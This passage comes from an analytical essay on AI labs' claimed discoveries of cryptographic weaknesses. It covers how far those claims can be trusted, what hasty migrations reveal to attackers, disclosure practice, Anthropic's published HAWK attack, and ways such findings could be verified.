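possible titles, and a computer that tries ten million a second gets through them in under two minutes. Rumours had probably made the job easier. CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is 'Virtually Certain' OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography 'Bombshells'* reports that Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, had heard of three supposed breakthroughs, and one of them concerned Ring-LWE, a lattice problem.

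Hashing the title together with a secret random string r, as a proper commitment does, would have prevented this. If r has 128 random bits, someone who already suspects the right title still has to try up to 2¹²⁸ values of r to confirm it. At a trillion attempts a second, trying them all would take about ten billion billion years. thezvi, whose timeline gives the hour the hash was cracked, notes that Hoskinson left out the random string.

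An unsalted hash, meaning one made without the random string, also lets a guesser confirm a correct guess. In 2008, Halvar Flake guessed most of Kaminsky's DNS attack, but readers couldn't tell whether he was right until someone who knew the secret confirmed it. DeBono had a hash to check against, so didn't need anyone's confirmation. The danger is greatest when the secret is short. If a lab found a weakness in an algorithm and published an unsalted hash of the algorithm's name, an outsider could probably recover the name in a few dozen guesses.

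The commitment was binding, so it still proved that its author knew the title. The leak may have calmed careful readers, because a quantum algorithm for lattices wouldn't let an ordinary computer break RSA. But a title doesn't show how much computation an attack needs. thezvi reports that the cryptocurrency investor Nic Carter concluded that projects would now drop lattice-based signatures for bulkier alternatives. That evening CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, including the lattice standards.

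### Who vouches for the unpublished weaknesses

On 2 December, before the labs had commented publicly, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some encryption systems, and called this a significant threat. In a second notice, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that recent AI advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, an Associated Press story, quotes both statements. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement supporting the government's advice.

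The NSA is well placed to judge the findings, since it employs many mathematicians and had been working with the labs. It also has an interest in the outcome, because it has been pressing companies for years to adopt post-quantum systems, and an alarming notice makes them hurry. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had privately asked both labs to suspend their cryptography research. AFP got no immediate reply from the agency. The reported request is more persuasive than the notice, because the NSA would have had little reason to make it if it thought the findings were empty.

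OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals that seldom make joint statements, and either would have been embarrassed to vouch for a false claim by the other. But both benefit when people think their models are powerful, and each lab's report supports the other's less than it appears to. They "separately found weaknesses", but not necessarily the same ones, and neither discovery confirms the other if the weaknesses differ. If both labs found the same weakness, the evidence that it is real is much stronger, but the secret is less safe because a third lab could presumably find it too. The companies have withheld their discovery dates, so outsiders can't rule out that one lab started looking after hearing about the other's success.

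The most informative evidence is that the companies moved up their own deadlines. A federal memo from June gives US agencies until the end of 2030 to replace the most important systems for agreeing on keys, until the end of 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 for most of the rest. Cloudflare's deadline had been 2029, but its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that "based on new information" the company was moving it to 2027 and hoped to finish most critical systems by the end of March. OpenAI and Anthropic moved their migrations from several years away to the first half of 2027. Engineers have to put off other projects to do this work, so a company is unlikely to order it just to support somebody else's publicity.

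Still, these companies had mostly promised to meet new deadlines, whereas the DNS vendors in 2008 had already finished months of work when they asked the public to believe Kaminsky. Outsiders will be able to check some of the promises in 2027, because anyone who connects to a server can see which kinds of encryption it offers. Cloudflare also sells security services, including protection against quantum attacks, so an alarm doesn't always hurt its business.

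The strength of this evidence depends on who checked the mathematics. Suppose a reader gives the claim even odds and thinks the NSA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Cloudflare were each 20 times as likely to act as they did if the claim were true than if it were false. The odds would then be 20³, or 8,000 to 1, if each had checked for itself, but 20 to 1, or about 95%, if the other two relied on the NSA. The public record is closer to the second case. The NSA attributes the discoveries to the labs, British officials declined to give details, and Prince doesn't say whether he saw a method or only a warning. Aaronson's sources came earlier, but their information must also have ultimately come from the labs.

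Even 95% confidence that the weaknesses exist is enough to act on, so the lack of independent checks matters more for judging how serious they are. Official descriptions range from "significant threat" to the British government's "no imminent risk", and both can be true because attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a method. A weakness that nobody can use until 2029 already matters for a secret that has to last until 2035. The new deadlines suggest that the people who have seen the most evidence expect trouble within a few years, but they may only show how fast a large company can replace its cryptography.

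### What the hurry gives away

Expensive action persuades people because it is visible, but that also lets attackers see where the weaknesses might be. On 2 December, the US government advised adopting the post-quantum standards, which pointed to the older systems, mainly RSA and elliptic curves. On 3 December, according to thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced that they were moving away from P-256, one of several elliptic curves that websites use to prove their identity and agree on keys.

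Naming P-256 in particular invites the guess that it is weak. There may be an innocent explanation, since every elliptic curve is vulnerable to a large quantum computer and both companies were leaving the older systems anyway, but that would be a reason to leave all the curves. Suppose an attacker considered ten systems equally likely to be the weak one, and thought that browser makers would turn against a particular system that week with probability 0.5 if it was weak and 0.05 if it wasn't. The announcement would raise the attacker's estimate for P-256 from 10% to about 53%. An attacker with a capable model would then have reason to spend money on attacking P-256, though the announcement doesn't provide a method.

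Google signed the industry statement and Mozilla did not, so Mozilla may have been acting on its own briefing or just following Google. If it was following Google, its announcement adds no information to Google's, either for attackers or for anyone weighing the evidence.

Kaminsky and the DNS vendors avoided a similar leak by choosing a broad repair that made many attacks harder at once. Replacing all the older systems together would hide this weakness in the same way, because quantum computers have long been reason enough to do it. But a browser can stop using one curve much sooner than the whole internet can change its cryptography. If P-256 is the weak system, the people who depend on it are better off with a quick change, even though it gives attackers a hint.

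### What the rumours cost

Relief soon turned into anger after the lattice papers appeared. Kostas Chalkias, co-founder of the blockchain company Mysten Labs, wrote that people had lost sleep two days in a row, drawn up contingency plans and wasted money on consultants. He added that the rumours had been allowed to continue while visibly affecting markets. Elliot Glazer called the secrecy a "failed attempt at 'responsible disclosure'" that had caused needless panic. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) takes its title from the verdict of Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company.

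Kobeissi had posted on 30 November that the result did not seem to affect Bitcoin or Ethereum. The next day he asked why saying so had been left to "random folks like me". Three researchers who had reviewed the main paper gave similar reassurance before its publication, in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), but they spoke anonymously, so readers couldn't judge their competence or interests. Anthropic could have said under its own name a week earlier that "we will soon publish a theoretical result that does not threaten any system in use" without helping an attacker.

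Glazer has a good case on the lattice papers. Secrecy protected nobody, because the attack was unusable. In Anthropic's defence, even the specialists at MIT needed time to establish that the draft was harmless, CIRG still expects others to improve the attack, and two weeks of outside review is not long. Anthropic's mistake was saying nothing publicly after the review began to leak. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell, a member of CIRG, told CNN that the publication date kept shifting and that Anthropic was "kind of lackadaisical about it".

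CIRG itself contributed to the confusion. Mallory Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that people took the founding of a body for calm communication as a sign of catastrophe. She wishes everyone had waited for the disclosure, and thinks responsible communication sometimes means not communicating yet. That is good advice for journalists, but a security chief whose board is asking whether the company is safe can't follow it. A group like CIRG would attract less attention if it had existed for years before its first case, like CERT/CC in software security.

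The false alarm about the papers also discredited the warning about real weaknesses. NPR reported that the fears of recent days had proved unfounded, which was true of the papers. But a reader could easily have concluded that the labs knew of no weaknesses in current systems, and the next day the NSA announced that they did. James Lyne, who runs the security training company SANS Institute, thinks that people had mixed up rumours about two separate processes. He wanted the labs to rebut the wilder claims much sooner.

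Denying wrong guesses about an undisclosed weakness can give away the right one, as it could have in 2008. On 4 December, the former fund manager Martin Shkreli spread a claim that someone had proved P = BQP, which would mean that ordinary computers could efficiently do whatever quantum computers can. Mark Chen of OpenAI flatly denied it. If people next ask Chen about RSA and then elliptic curves, a refusal to comment on either will give them a clue. A lab can avoid this by announcing beforehand that it will comment only on a fixed list of questions, such as whether users need to do anything this week.

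Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, criticised the communications on the evening of 2 December and wanted researchers at least to name the affected algorithms and the size of the effect. Both matter, and the leaked title had named the mathematics but not how much computation an attack would take. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. If the labs had found one that takes 2¹¹⁰, users of P-256 could take their time replacing it, but at 2⁷⁰ a wealthy government might already be able to afford the attack. Bitcoin owners would also like to know whether the weakness extends to the different curve that bitcoin relies on.

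The labs reply that they consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They can also argue that most users don't need the details, because the remedy is the same for every older system. That is a fair answer for a company whose software updates itself, but not for an organisation that must decide which of thousands of devices to replace first. Stating the size of the effect does, however, give competitors a target, as the resource figures for Google's hidden quantum circuits did in the spring. Naming the algorithm and giving a rough range, such as "at least ten years of work for any computer that exists", would help defenders more than attackers, particularly now that the browsers offer a clue to the name.

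Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of zero-knowledge proofs, argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since adversaries will make similar discoveries whether or not American labs stop. The labs quoted her in their statement, and AFP took this as a sign that they had not stopped. Her argument also limits how long anyone should rely on silence, because if adversaries are likely to find the same weaknesses, the embargo will protect people only until they do.

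Chris Peikert, a member of CIRG, had urged labs on 20 November to publish the attacks that failed, which would reveal no exploit. In Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, he argues that uncertainty about what AI can do to widely used systems does real damage. CIRG later asked labs to say how much effort they had devoted to each system as well. This information is essential because finding nothing wrong with ML-KEM is good evidence of its security after a year of searching with the best model, but almost worthless after an afternoon.

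### The attack that anyone could run

Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery differently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, then published a full paper with demonstration code.

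On HAWK-256, a small version the designers provided as a challenge, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the released code takes about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores, and can generate fresh keys to test itself on. A sceptic can therefore make a key Anthropic has never seen and watch the program recover the secret half. For the larger versions, the estimated work fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², so they are still impractical to break.

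Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who later joined CIRG, wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that verifying an attack like this is extremely easy because the finder can send out the code for anyone to try. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication. They had worked on it for years and had strong reason to look for a mistake in the attack, so their withdrawal is strong evidence that it works.

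Anthropic could publish everything because nobody was using HAWK. But a full account doesn't always make a result easy to check. The same announcement included a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. The attack would need 2⁸⁹ operations, so nobody can run it. The model took a week to devise it, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. Green wasn't sure the attack would still be faster once all the details were accounted for.

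The unpublished weaknesses may have two problems. The labs are keeping the methods secret, and if the weaknesses pose no immediate threat, the attacks probably can't yet run against keys of the size people use.

### Could a challenge or a proof settle it?

A lab could show that it has a working attack by solving a problem set by a sceptic. The chief executive of the cryptocurrency firm BitGo proposed a crude version of this in August, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real organisations' systems. He put 100 bitcoin, worth about $6 million, in a public wallet and dared Anthropic to take them, according to IBTimes UK's *Bitgo CEO Challenges Anthropic To Steal $6M in Bitcoin*. The money was still there two days later. That proves very little, since a company may decline the challenge for many reasons, and the wallet tests a whole system of keys and safeguards.

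A better challenge would use a key made for the purpose and small enough for the new attack to break. The best published general attack on a b-bit elliptic curve takes about 2^(b/2) operations. Suppose a new method took 2^(0.35b).

| Size of curve | Best published attack | Supposed new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 160 bits | 2⁸⁰ | 2⁵⁶ |
| 256 bits, as in P-256 | 2¹²⁸ | About 2⁹⁰ |

The full-size curve would still be safe for now, but a large lab could carry out 2⁵⁶ operations, while 2⁸⁰ is far more than anyone is publicly known to have performed on a problem of this kind. CIRG could generate a random 160-bit key, publish the public half and give the labs a month to find the private half. If they returned it, anyone could check it in a fraction of a second, and the answer would reveal nothing about the method except that it had worked. As with HAWK-256, experts would then have to judge how the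 work required for the attack grows with key size.

The demonstration would confirm that elliptic curves are the weak system, and the size of the solved key would reveal the effect's minimum size. If the labs want to keep both secret, they can't use this demonstration. CIRG could reduce the leak by posing the challenge privately and reporting only that the labs had solved a problem beyond the reach of any published attack. The public would then have to take CIRG's word, but CIRG wouldn't need to see how the labs solved it.

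If the attack takes too much computation to run even on small keys, the labs would have to prove the mathematical claim that an algorithm requiring a certain amount of computation exists. They could in principle do this with a zero-knowledge proof. The lab would write the argument in Lean, then prove that it holds a file that the Lean checker accepts as a proof of the claim, without showing the file. Google's proof for its circuits was simpler because Google could run the circuits on test inputs. The labs would be hiding a long chain of reasoning, and running the entire checker inside a zero-knowledge proof would take an enormous amount of computation.

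The statement would also have to be public. Green warns that a formal proof is only as good as the wording of its theorem, which human experts have to examine. A careless definition of "cost" could make the claim true but meaningless. Many cryptographic attacks depend on unproved assumptions that work well in experiments, and a lab whose attack relies on one could not produce the Lean file.

A panel that reads the method is probably the best available check for findings of that kind. CIRG has already done this for the lattice papers. It used AI models to help optimise the attack before estimating the resources it would need, so that its reassurance did not depend on Anthropic having found the best version. The same people could read the unpublished work under an embargo and answer Buterin's questions as far as they thought safe. Some of them have ties to cryptocurrency companies, which would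 have a great deal of money at stake, so CIRG would need to say who took part.
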